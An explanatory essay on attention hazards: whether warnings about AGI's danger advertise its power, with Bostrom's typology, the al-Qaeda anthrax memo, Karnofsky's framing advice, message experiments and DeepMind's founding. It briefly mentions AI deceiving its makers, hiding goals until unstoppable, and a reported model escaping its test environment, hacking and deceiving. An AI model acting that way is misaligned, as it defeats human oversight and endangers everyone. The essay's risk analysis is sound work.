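# Attention hazards and the danger of advertising AGI's power

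## What an attention hazard is, and why AGI looked like one

An attention hazard is a risk that people create by drawing attention to a potent idea, even when the idea is already public. In the debate over artificial intelligence, the term refers to the worry that warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, will make some people want to build it. To explain why AGI would be dangerous, a speaker has to explain that it would be powerful, and some listeners focus on its power. In the 2000s and 2010s, this worry was strong in the small community that studied catastrophic risks from AI, and it affected what its members were willing to say in public.

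The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, who surveyed the ways knowledge can hurt people in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by how the information travels, listing six modes: data, ideas, attention, templates (examples that others copy), signalling (what sending a message reveals about the sender) and evocation (a vivid account that stirs up reactions a dry one would not).

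The information hazards that matter most for AGI are data, idea and attention hazards, and germ weapons illustrate all three. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard because the specifics are dangerous. The general idea of breeding bacteria to resist antibiotics is an idea hazard because a suitably prepared developer can work out the details alone. Bostrom thinks that a bare demonstration can have a similar effect, since once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, the others know that it is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when the sequence and the idea are already public. If a government starts to devote its speeches to the threat of viral attack, it publishes nothing new, but an adversary who follows the speeches still learns that viruses worry informed people more than explosives or chemical weapons do.

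People sometimes use "information hazard" to mean only knowledge that harms the person who acquires it, such as a film spoiler. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* treats this as a misuse because such cases are only a subset of information hazards. With dangerous technologies, the harm falls mostly on people who never heard the information.

### Why repeating a published idea can do harm

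Repetition matters because, as Bostrom points out, there are countless ways of hurting people, and an adversary must find out which will serve him best before he builds anything. Suppose that a group has a hundred candidate methods and only one would work. If the group goes through them in random order, it will examine about fifty, on average, before it finds the right one. Then a worried official gives a series of speeches about five of the hundred, including the one that works. If the group searches only those five, it needs about three tries on average. The official has cut the search by more than nine tenths by telling the group where informed people think the danger lies, without revealing a recipe or any new technical fact.

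This is awkward for anyone whose job is defence. The better the defenders are at picking out their own worst vulnerabilities, the more their published conclusions are worth to an attacker. Bostrom therefore rejects the common reply that an idea in the public domain can do no further damage. Each new discussion makes the idea more salient, and he takes the buzz around an idea as one index of how much there is in it. (A clumsy attempt at suppression sends the same signal, since a secret that somebody guards is probably worth having.)

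Biologists have faced this problem too. Researchers published the methods they had used to assemble the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from scratch, and journalists responded by spelling out what else those methods might make possible. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) calls the episode an instructive example of how efficiently journalists spread true and possibly harmful information.

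How much the extra attention matters depends on who is listening. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that if the bad actors are few and highly sophisticated, sharing easy-to-find facts widely does little harm, because they probably know them already or will soon rediscover them. Sharing is riskier if the bad actors are many and unsophisticated, because the easy insight may be something many of them could not work out alone. They also argue that information is highly dangerous only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available information already provides. This implies that the degree of an attention hazard varies, and that it can shrink as more people learn the information anyway.

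Bostrom's typology catalogues the harms information can do, but it does not advise anyone to keep quiet. He says explicitly that he does not try to determine how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Near the end he adds that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. He also raises the possibility that thinking about existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential) might itself do more harm than good, because people who get a good idea are tempted to share it. His reply is little more than a hope that, on balance, such work reduces the risks it studies. In the discussion under the Convergence Analysis guide, its author makes the related point that an information hazard is a risk of some harm and need not be a risk of net harm.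 Calling a warning an attention hazard therefore identifies a possible harm without showing that it outweighs the warning's benefits.

### The al-Qaeda memo

In one case outside AI, the adversary himself described the effect in writing. After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed that they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's Military Committee. One file was a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce much of it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* (2009). Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading about biological weapons, wrote that despite their extreme danger, al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by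 repeatedly expressing concerns" that people could make them simply, from easily available materials.

The message fits Bostrom's model closely. The knowledge was in print, since al-Zawahiri was working from a book and attached references to other books and to articles in leading scientific journals. By his own account, he had started researching the subject because the other side was alarmed about it.

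It is less clear how much his sentence proves. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of a television appearance in November 1997, in which William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same quantity of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda's formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, also included a committee for such weapons years before Cohen's appearance. American alarm therefore probably did not create al-Qaeda's interest in these weapons, but it may well have directed that interest towards biological ones, which is all that the search mechanism requires. Lewis and colleagues overstate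 the evidence when they write that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme.

Very little came of the programme. Al-Zawahiri and Atef started it in May 1999 on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist who worked for them failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar when the coalition intervened in October 2001. Al-Zawahiri had heard that the weapons were simple to make, but al-Qaeda found them difficult, and Pita and Gunaratna note that even military programmes have struggled with them. The memo is therefore a slightly imperfect example of an attention hazard, since Bostrom's definition covers true information. The most enticing part of what al-Zawahiri picked up was an exaggeration, so warnings can evidently also attract people by overstating a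 danger.

A listener with a state's resources can go much further than al-Qaeda could with a few thousand dollars. Lewis and colleagues cite Japan, whose leaders took the Geneva Protocol, the interwar treaty against chemical and biological warfare, as a sign that Western powers thought biological weapons useful. Japan went on to develop such weapons and used them in the Second World War. In both cases, public disapproval or fear of a weapon led others to think it was worth having.

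### From enemies to builders

AGI looked like an attention hazard because the idea was old and public, but few people with money or talent to spare took it seriously. Definitions of AGI have always varied. In 2011, Bostrom wrote of "general powers of reasoning exceeding those of human beings", which is a higher standard than matching people at most intellectual work, and Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* notes that there is still little agreement on what would qualify. But Bostrom could cite literature going back to 1993 on the core idea, that machines might overtake human intelligence and become extremely powerful, and he restated it in the paper that defined the hazard.

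Much the same argument about search applies to AGI. A gifted programmer choosing a career, or an investor looking for something to fund, also has many options, most of which will amount to little. Warning them that one of these, AGI, could decide the fate of the world also directs their attention to it.

In AGI's case, the listener the AI-risk community feared was usually not an adversary. That listener might be an ambitious person who heard about a machine that could do nearly anything, or someone who accepted every word about the danger and concluded that somebody careful had better build the machine first. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, caricatures the second reaction in a short dialogue in which people announce that AI might kill everyone and propose "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness" as the remedy. She also observes that many people from AI safety have gone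 into capabilities work (research, engineering or funding that makes AI systems more powerful), and that some run organisations that do it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the "doomer" canon with inspiring Sam Altman to found OpenAI, but it only asserts this in passing, and the claim needs more support.

Bostrom's typology sorts hazards by their effects as well as their modes of transfer. It separates adversarial risks, in which an enemy or competitor gains strength, from development hazards, in which progress in some field produces capabilities that lead to harm whether or not anybody is competing. A technology likely to cause a severe accident would be a development hazard. Al-Zawahiri's memo records an attention hazard that might have strengthened an enemy. The fear about AGI was that attention would speed up the development of a technology that could cause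 harm no matter who built it, even people who meant well.

The argument for silence is weaker in one respect when the listener is a would-be builder of AGI rather than an enemy seeking germ weapons. The danger of germ weapons attracts someone who wants to kill people. But if the warning about AGI is right, a badly made one ruins its builder along with everyone else, so the part of the message about danger gives him a reason to stop. For the message to spur him on instead, he has to believe the claim about power and also either discount the danger or trust himself to manage it. Al-Zawahiri didn't have to take that second step. Much of the disagreement over whether to warn people is about how often listeners take it.

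The same substitution also removes the usual protections. Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to disclose hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones, which assumes that the two are different people. With AGI, the conscientious engineer who most needs the warning might plausibly build it herself, so no choice of journal or venue can warn her without also telling a potential builder how powerful AGI could be. Her good intentions are not much of a safeguard either, if nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely. She may also have the skills and the ability to raise money that al-Qaeda lacked.

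Many of the people who worried about this gathered around the online forum LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For a long time, the prevailing view at MIRI was that too much talk about how powerful AI could get would only excite other people and make them go faster. Yet some of those who worried had been among the first people tempted by the idea of building AGI. The institute had planned to build a "Friendly AI", an AGI with safe goals, according to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. An older forum post, *MIRI strategy*, uses the label "Eliezer1999ish" for the trap of building an AI just to see how it works.

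Not everyone in these circles favoured discretion. *MIRI strategy* questioned why the institute had produced no pamphlet or video for the general public, and argued that this should be its top priority because a small organisation could realistically persuade large numbers of people but not be the first to create an AI. Grace, however, remembers that "Don't actively speed up AI progress" was popular advice around her, while people tended to dismiss actively slowing it down. Keeping quiet about AGI's power suited that outlook well, since it required nothing of anyone outside the community.

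Whether the worry ever justified silence depends first on counterfactual acceleration, the part of any speed-up in AI that would not have happened without the warning in question. One has to weigh that against the precautions people failed to take because nobody had warned them. Whether the worry still applies is a separate question, and somebody could consistently hold that silence was right in 2005 and pointless twenty years later. An attention hazard requires a potent idea that people are neglecting. One more warning will draw little new attention to AGI if everyone who could build or pay for it is already looking at it, but it could draw plenty if some of them, such as a finance minister or the manager of a large fund, have still not grasped how far the technology might go.

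## How a warning about AGI also advertises it

Someone who has to convince sceptics that AGI is dangerous usually ends up making six claims. They say that AGI is possible, that it could arrive soon, that it would be extremely powerful, and that whoever got it first would have a decisive advantage over everyone else. They also say that it could ruin its builders along with the rest of humanity, and that this would happen through some specific route, such as an AI hiding its real goals until nobody can stop it.

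Most of the claims on that list could also appear in a pitch to investors. An engineer who believes that AGI is possible and near has reason to think her own work could help bring it about. If she also believes it would be powerful, she will expect an enormous reward. If she thinks it would give a decisive advantage, she has reason to hurry, because coming second would be worth very little. Only the claim that AGI could ruin its builders is a straightforward reason to stay away. Describing a specific route to that ruin makes it easier to believe but may also help somebody cause it.

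The warning that AGI might kill everybody depends on most of the claims that make AGI attractive, so a speaker can't simply leave those claims out. But a speaker who is unsure whether AGI would give anybody a decisive advantage can drop that claim without weakening the warning, because AGI might kill everybody without ever giving anybody a lasting lead.

Some versions of the warning emphasize power more than others. The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task) is the power it confers, whether or not it escapes human control. In his main example, a doomsday cultist asks an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Nielsen may well be right about the danger, but his version deters builders less than the story of a machine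 that turns on its makers, because an immensely powerful, obedient AI sounds worth owning. He expects the methods for building such an AI to spread, which would expose its owner to people like the cultist, but a listener has to follow the argument one step further to see that.

Merely claiming that AGI is possible might speed up its development. Some AI-safety researchers have pointed out on forums that anyone who calls AGI dangerous is also saying that it offers great power. Learning that something can be done is sometimes most of the discovery, as Bostrom observed of the first nuclear explosion. A detailed warning can reveal more. To show that AGI would be deadly by default, a speaker may argue that there are undiscovered algorithms that work across many domains and would produce sudden jumps in ability. A researcher who has spent years tuning existing methods for small benchmark gains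 could take this as advice to look for such algorithms. This is a problem for the proposal to warn only people who already work at the leading AI companies. Its rationale is that nobody can tempt them into a field they are already in, but a warning could still change what they work on.

This argument is probably weaker than it seems. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which proves that such explosions are possible, a warning about AGI is only an assertion by someone who hasn't built it. A firm sceptic has little reason to change his mind because a worried person disagrees. Warnings should have more effect on people who already half believe AGI is possible and have never considered working on it.

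### The listener who stops halfway

Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the basic mechanism in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). He imagines someone who wants a friend to care about AI risk and plans to argue that AI could become very powerful within our lifetimes, and that building it too quickly or incautiously could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without accepting some version of the first claim, so the speaker starts there. But the first claim is also easier to understand, and the friend comes away believing only that one. The friend then decides that people or countries he likes should be the first to build powerful AI, and goes to help them.

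In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has adopted the competition frame, in which the main question about AI is who builds it first. The speaker hoped to convey the caution frame, in which the main worry is that hasty development could harm everyone, including the builders. Karnofsky's earlier essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, introduced both frames and explained why he expected people to overrate competition. People get more excited about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about preventing sloppy design from harming everyone, and they tend to be too sure who the good guys are. Acting on the competition frame can also be lucrative and exciting, for example when it means speeding up a favoured laboratory, whereas acting on the caution frame can mean discouraging investors. Finally, people find it easy to fear a rival, but an AI with its own goals reminds them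 of *The Terminator*, which makes the danger harder to take seriously.

Karnofsky took both frames seriously and acknowledged that they can overlap. A thoroughly cautious person might still favour haste, to give one country enough of a lead that it can slow down later.

As evidence that real listeners behave like the friend, he writes that he has seen something like this story in "multiple significant instances", but adds that he shouldn't give specific examples. His job put him in a good position to see such cases, and his discretion is understandable. But outsiders can't check whether the warning made these people want to build AI or gave them a respectable reason to do what they already wanted. He is most worried about people in and around governments, especially in national security. Still, he explicitly rejects the view that the warnings had done more harm than good by the time he wrote.

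Karnofsky's friend never takes in the danger, so the story leaves out the other kind of would-be builder, who accepts the danger and trusts himself to manage it. Sam Altman came close to this position in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which suggested that if nobody could stop AI from being built, it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first. A clearer explanation of the danger would help with the friend, but it might only make the second kind of builder more determined.

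Some people in the AI-safety community argue that the ideas of AI doom and an AI race reinforce each other. People who warn of doom and people who race to build AGI both believe that it is coming soon and will be overwhelmingly powerful. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make safe, so when one camp persuades someone of these shared beliefs, that person might join the other. A visible race makes doom easier to imagine, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably made more people worry about AI than all earlier outreach combined. A vivid account of doom can in turn make AGI look like the only project that matters, especially to someone who sees himself as the responsible one.

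Defenders of warnings usually reply that warnings also draw people into safety research and build support for laws that would slow AI down, and that these effects could easily be larger than the advertising effect. The two camps do seem to share those premises, but that doesn't determine how many recruits each gains. If a warning produces ten campaigners for regulation and one new founder, each idea still helps spread the other. Whether the warning was worth giving then depends on how much that founder can do.

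### When it pays to join

A little arithmetic helps to show which beliefs matter. Suppose that an engineer is deciding whether to join an AGI project. Let *w* be the chance that the project wins, *V* the value of the prize, *d* the chance that AGI ends in a disaster that makes the prize worthless, and *c* what she gives up by joining. She joins if

$$w \cdot V \cdot (1-d) > c$$

The numbers here are invented, and few people choose a career this way. Let *w* be 0.1 and *c* be 20 throughout.

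| What the engineer believes | V | d | Value of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a modestly useful product | 10 | 0 | 1 | Stays out |
| AGI is an enormous prize | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | Joins |
| AGI is an enormous prize and will probably end in disaster | 1,000 | 0.9 | 10 | Stays out |
| The same, but her joining would cut the chance of disaster by 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 10 + 50 = 60 | Joins |

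Before the warning, she has no reason to join. She joins if she stops listening after the part about AGI's power, but not if she also hears about the danger. The extra 50 in the bottom row is the value she puts on making AGI safer. If avoiding a disaster is worth 1,000 to her, cutting its probability by 0.05 is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is enough for her to join even after hearing the whole warning.

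If the engineer doesn't believe she would make AGI safer, the rule keeps her out only when *d* is greater than 1 − *c*/(*wV*). With a prize of 1,000, that threshold is 0.8, so a speaker who has convinced her of the prize must also convince her that disaster is more than 80% likely. With a prize of 10,000, the threshold rises to 0.98. The more impressive the speaker makes AGI sound, the more likely disaster has to seem to keep her from joining. Most AI researchers think disaster is far less likely than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. At 5%, joining is worth 95 to the engineer.

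The engineer who hopes to make AGI safer may not care about the prize. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, joining is worthwhile once she believes that her presence cuts its probability by more than two percentage points. If she thinks the loss would be 10,000, a fifth of a percentage point is enough. A graver warning therefore gives her a stronger reason to join, provided that she trusts herself to reduce the risk. But she could be wrong and increase it instead. If her project would spur on its rivals and raise the chance of disaster by five percentage points, then with a loss of 1,000 she should subtract 50 instead of adding it, which makes joining worth −40.

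The rule also counts a disaster only as losing the prize, and leaves out the harm the engineer causes. This is reasonable if she thinks somebody else will build AGI anyway, with the same risk. But if nobody would build it without her project, joining creates the risk. At *d* = 0.9 she should then subtract another 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 90 from the 10 she hoped to gain, and no sensible person would join. Telling people that AGI is coming whatever they do therefore advertises it more strongly than it seems to, because it removes a decent person's best reason not to join.

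### Why the danger stays vague

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen explained why it is difficult to describe AGI's danger more vividly to listeners, who tend to grasp its power and miss the danger. The most direct way to argue that a technology could end humanity is to describe a detailed path to that outcome, and any real progress on the description makes the outcome more likely. For example, publishing cheap, verifiable instructions for making an antimatter bomb at home would prove that such bombs threaten everyone, but it would also create the threat. Nielsen had heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never explain convincingly how things will go wrong. He understood the frustration, but he thought the vagueness was worth preserving. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he wrote that people are "naturally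 and wisely" hesitant to develop or share such scenarios.

He also argues that if people can already describe a path to catastrophe in detail, finding that path doesn't take superhuman intelligence. An example concrete enough to convince a sceptic will therefore tend to be about something other than superintelligence.

A responsible speaker can describe AGI's power vividly but has to become vague about the danger when a sceptic asks for details. In Bostrom's terms, this avoids a data hazard but makes the attention hazard worse, because the listener comes away with a clearer idea of what AGI could do than of how it could go wrong.

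Nielsen's problem has limits, though. He points out that a strong enough argument can also prevent the catastrophe it describes. If someone in the early 1940s had publicised a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. A warning is also mainly at risk of serving as a recipe when it details the last steps of a catastrophe, such as the choice of weapon. Explaining how training might reward an AI for seeming honest when it isn't doesn't help anyone make a virus. That explanation bears on whether an AI would turn against its own builder, so the part of the warning most useful to a builder is also among the safest to spell out.

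### Karnofsky's advice on wording

Karnofsky recommends choosing messages that are hard to take as an invitation to build powerful AI. He is wary of two kinds of message when they spread on their own. One is general talk about how important powerful AI will be and how soon it might arrive. The other is the claim that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how, or with the emphasis on risks that are easy to understand. He expects this claim to have much the same effect as the general talk, because calling something dangerous tends to imply that it is powerful and important. The claim can also backfire later, if people with only a crude idea of the risk see developers fix a simple problem, decide that the danger has passed and call for AI to be developed at full speed.

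He would rather people heard that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would be in conflict with all humans. He singles this out as directly showing why it might be a mistake to rush to build AI oneself. He also wants people to understand that an AI might behave deceptively, so reassuring tests could mislead, and that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they deploy a powerful system. He then lists the value of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), the need for companies to do more than commercial incentives require, and how unprepared the world is in general.

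The first of these messages raises *d* for the engineer in the calculation. The message about deception is more useful because it weakens her confidence that she would notice trouble in time, which had persuaded her to return after she accepted the danger.

Praising alignment research is riskier than Karnofsky allows. Nielsen argues that most concrete alignment work also makes AI more capable and easier to sell. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was notorious because users could easily get it to do terrible things, and Nielsen thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved the same way, AI would still get only minor mentions deep inside the newspaper. People who take the risk seriously can therefore do practical alignment work, which may be the only way to make AI safe, or refuse because the work hastens what they fear. Nielsen calls this the alignment dilemma and says he is torn. Karnofsky's friend could hear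 the whole warning, do alignment research with the best intentions and still speed AI up.

Karnofsky knew that his "most important century" series had broken his own first rule by arguing at length that AI could be a huge deal, and soon. In a footnote, he lists several precautions he took. He put a time frame in the title because he expected it to excite the readers he wanted more than the people he was most worried about. He published two pieces that brought up misaligned AI, one of them by a guest, before he discussed how soon transformative AI might arrive. He wrote extensively about the dangers of overemphasising competition, and he ended the series with an argument against being too "action-oriented". He accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them, because he thought people who came to him would treat the subject more carefully. He doesn't claim to be sure he got all the trade-offs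 right.

These precautions work largely by selecting the audience. Someone who reads a long series of essays to the end will probably reach the part about caution, and quiet promotion keeps out some of the people who wouldn't. That suits an essayist, but a campaign that needs millions of voters can't choose its audience this way, and most voters will hear only one or two sentences.

### What the wording experiments have measured

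Researchers have tested many AI messages on the public, but the main experiments measure beliefs, political attitudes or, in one case, behaviour in a game. They don't measure whether the messages make some listeners want to build AI or invest their own money in it, which is the predicted effect of an attention hazard. They can still show whether particular steps in Karnofsky's story are plausible.

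The largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and by 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It is hard to tell whether the headlines made AI seem more powerful or more dangerous, because the question asked how likely AI was to cause the harm or to be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed a similar problem and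 later asked about likelihood and impact separately. They measured 19 outcomes, including AI's perceived power, feelings towards AI and support for a petition, but none concerned working on AI or investing in it.

There is some evidence that newcomers can understand the danger quickly. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and took questions, some of them sceptical. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The wide answer bands exaggerate that jump, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. This counts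 slightly against Karnofsky's view that (b) is hard to get across, since these people took in at least some of it in about an hour. But there was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

The people best able to build AI may be harder to persuade of its danger. None of the ten self-described experts in the Harvard audience raised their estimates, and two lowered them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts read articles about AI safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show a significant effect. If this pattern holds in larger samples, people who warn about AGI can't count on the danger to offset the attraction of its power for experts, who already know about the power and would be discounting the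 danger.

Ordinary voters seem to respond weakly to extinction warnings. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall. Extinction warnings probably don't prompt many ordinary voters to found AI companies either. However, Trippenbach and colleagues remark that members of the AI-safety community are unusual in being moved to act by warnings of mortal danger. The same may be true of would-be founders.

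A real incident can be more persuasive than a general warning. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious held that summer to test messages on AI risk. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, all of whom run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Participants now found catastrophic risk plausible. The firm published neither group sizes nor scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the result suggests a partial way round Nielsen's problem, because a speaker can describe something that has already happened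 without inventing a new path to disaster. The groups also heard a script that openly advertised AI's power, and they disbelieved many of its claims about health, longevity and the economy.

An older experiment comes closer to testing the hazard because it asked about investment, though by the government and in military AI. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, American respondents read that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some then read an article that urged heavy investment to stay ahead, some read a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and some read an appeal to common humanity. The warning reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, the opposite of what the hazard predicts, while the other articles had little effect. But the warning described an ordinary war, a danger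 people can understand without learning about machine intelligence. All respondents, including those who read no article, had first been told about the race, so the experiment can't show how that news affected them.

Polls since then suggest that the competition frame is common among Americans but does not override all their other concerns. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, among 2,000 respondents, those more familiar with AI applications considered American leadership more important, even after adjusting for sex, age and education. Karnofsky might have expected that, but the correlation may arise because people who like technology both use it more and want their country to lead in it. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader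 in AI. But when Change Research asked voters to choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant ceding the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

People already in a race may give surprisingly little weight to danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play an online game in which pairs of companies competed to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. Every Unsafe choice raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, that risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players in the 90% group still chose Unsafe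 about as often as those in the 60% group.

Their rivals' choices mattered more. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses, so the findings need to be replicated. Their game is the closest thing to a test of *d* in the engineer's arithmetic, but it can't settle the matter because it starts once the race is underway, so nobody could decline to join, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. If real developers behave the same way, a warning is most likely to work before they join the race.

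To test the hazard directly, researchers could give different warnings to randomly chosen computer-science students or investors, then record where they applied for jobs or what they funded. Even that could miss the effect, because the hazard depends on very unusual people. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would respond to a warning by founding an AI company that would not otherwise exist. An experiment as large as Hoes and Gilardi's would have about a nine-in-ten chance of including no such person. Its average results could look reassuring even if the same warning, read by a few million people, would produce dozens of new companies.

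## Whether warnings helped to create DeepMind and OpenAI

Founders are too rare to appear in most experiments, but those of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have left interviews, emails and sworn testimony. All three laboratories came out of circles in which people worried about AGI. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy said in an interview that Michael Nielsen thinks one of the biggest effects of concern about existential risk from AI was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger was careful not to endorse this opinion.

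A warning can help create a laboratory by inspiring a founder, persuading an investor to fund it, or drawing researchers to work there. In each case, the warning was an attention hazard only if someone acted on it and AI advanced faster as a result. There is much stronger evidence that people acted on warnings than that AI advanced faster because they did.

### DeepMind's founders

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg credits a 2000 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky is now the best-known voice of AI doom, but in 2000 he was an enthusiast, and his talk probably encouraged people to build AGI more than it warned them about it. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of Kevin Roose's 2025 New York Times profile, describes a young man enchanted by the singularity, the hypothetical point at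 which AI surpasses human intelligence, who wanted to build AGI himself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who met the teenage Yudkowsky, recalls that he seemed to think nobody else on the planet was smart enough to do it. By his own later account, Yudkowsky lost his early confidence that a superintelligence would turn out well only in the few years after 2000.

Legg has also named Ray Kurzweil's hopeful book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as an influence. He told TIME that he read it while working as a software engineer and then arrived at his forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to return to university and start a PhD in AI in 2003. Zack Davis, a long-standing member of Yudkowsky's circle, argues in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* (2025) that Yudkowsky influenced the people behind the big laboratories in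 a way that Kurzweil never did, because Yudkowsky's reasoning sounded credible to engineers while Kurzweil's visions sounded like religion. That may be true of Silicon Valley in general, but it fits Legg poorly, since he was an engineer and Kurzweil did influence him.

By 2009 Legg was giving warnings of his own. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes a lecture Legg gave that year, when he was a researcher at University College London and met Hassabis there. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk, possibly the same one, that Legg gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College on 31 October. Legg spent around 30 of his 43 slides, and some 100 minutes, on algorithms that could learn to play simple games without being told how to win, and a dozen more slides on how brains learn from reward. On the last slide, he warned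 that by the early 2020s he expected many groups to be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results to get access to supercomputers, while nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

The talk is a very good example of a warning that doubles as an advertisement, because almost all of it explained why AGI was feasible and how somebody might build it. Wood considered two responses. One was to move research effort towards safe AI, which seemed very hard because so many groups worked independently. The other was to hope that AGI would take longer, which seemed reckless. He didn't consider asking the researchers to stop. The first commenter under his post suggested that people could probably make AGI safe only once they understood how it worked, which is also an argument for building it. Legg co-founded DeepMind the following year.

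Still, the lecture can't have converted Legg, who had held these beliefs for years. Hassabis had his own reasons for wanting to build AGI. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history on LessWrong, he sees himself as a pure scientist who wants to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", although he shared its assumption that a single project would have the best chance of producing safe AI, and imagined gathering an elite team in a secluded research centre. Ideas about risk seem to have shaped the kind of laboratory he wanted, but there is little sign that they made him want to build AGI.

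### How DeepMind got its money

The AI-risk community's part in funding DeepMind is better established. Legg and Hassabis went to the United States to find seed capital. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which also retells Mallaby, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky's institute ran for people who took the singularity seriously, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor, putting in $2.25 million. Keach Hagey tells this story in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman.

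Thiel doesn't seem to have invested in DeepMind out of fear, so this isn't a clear case of a warning that backfired. According to the LessWrong review, he was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have, and by late 2012 he had decided against investing more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind by making an introduction, which he could have done without giving public warnings and could have declined to do while still giving them. The introduction did depend indirectly on his public work, because he probably wouldn't have known either Thiel or Legg if he had never written or spoken about AGI. But a rule against helping people to build AGI would have prevented it more reliably than a rule against discussing the danger.

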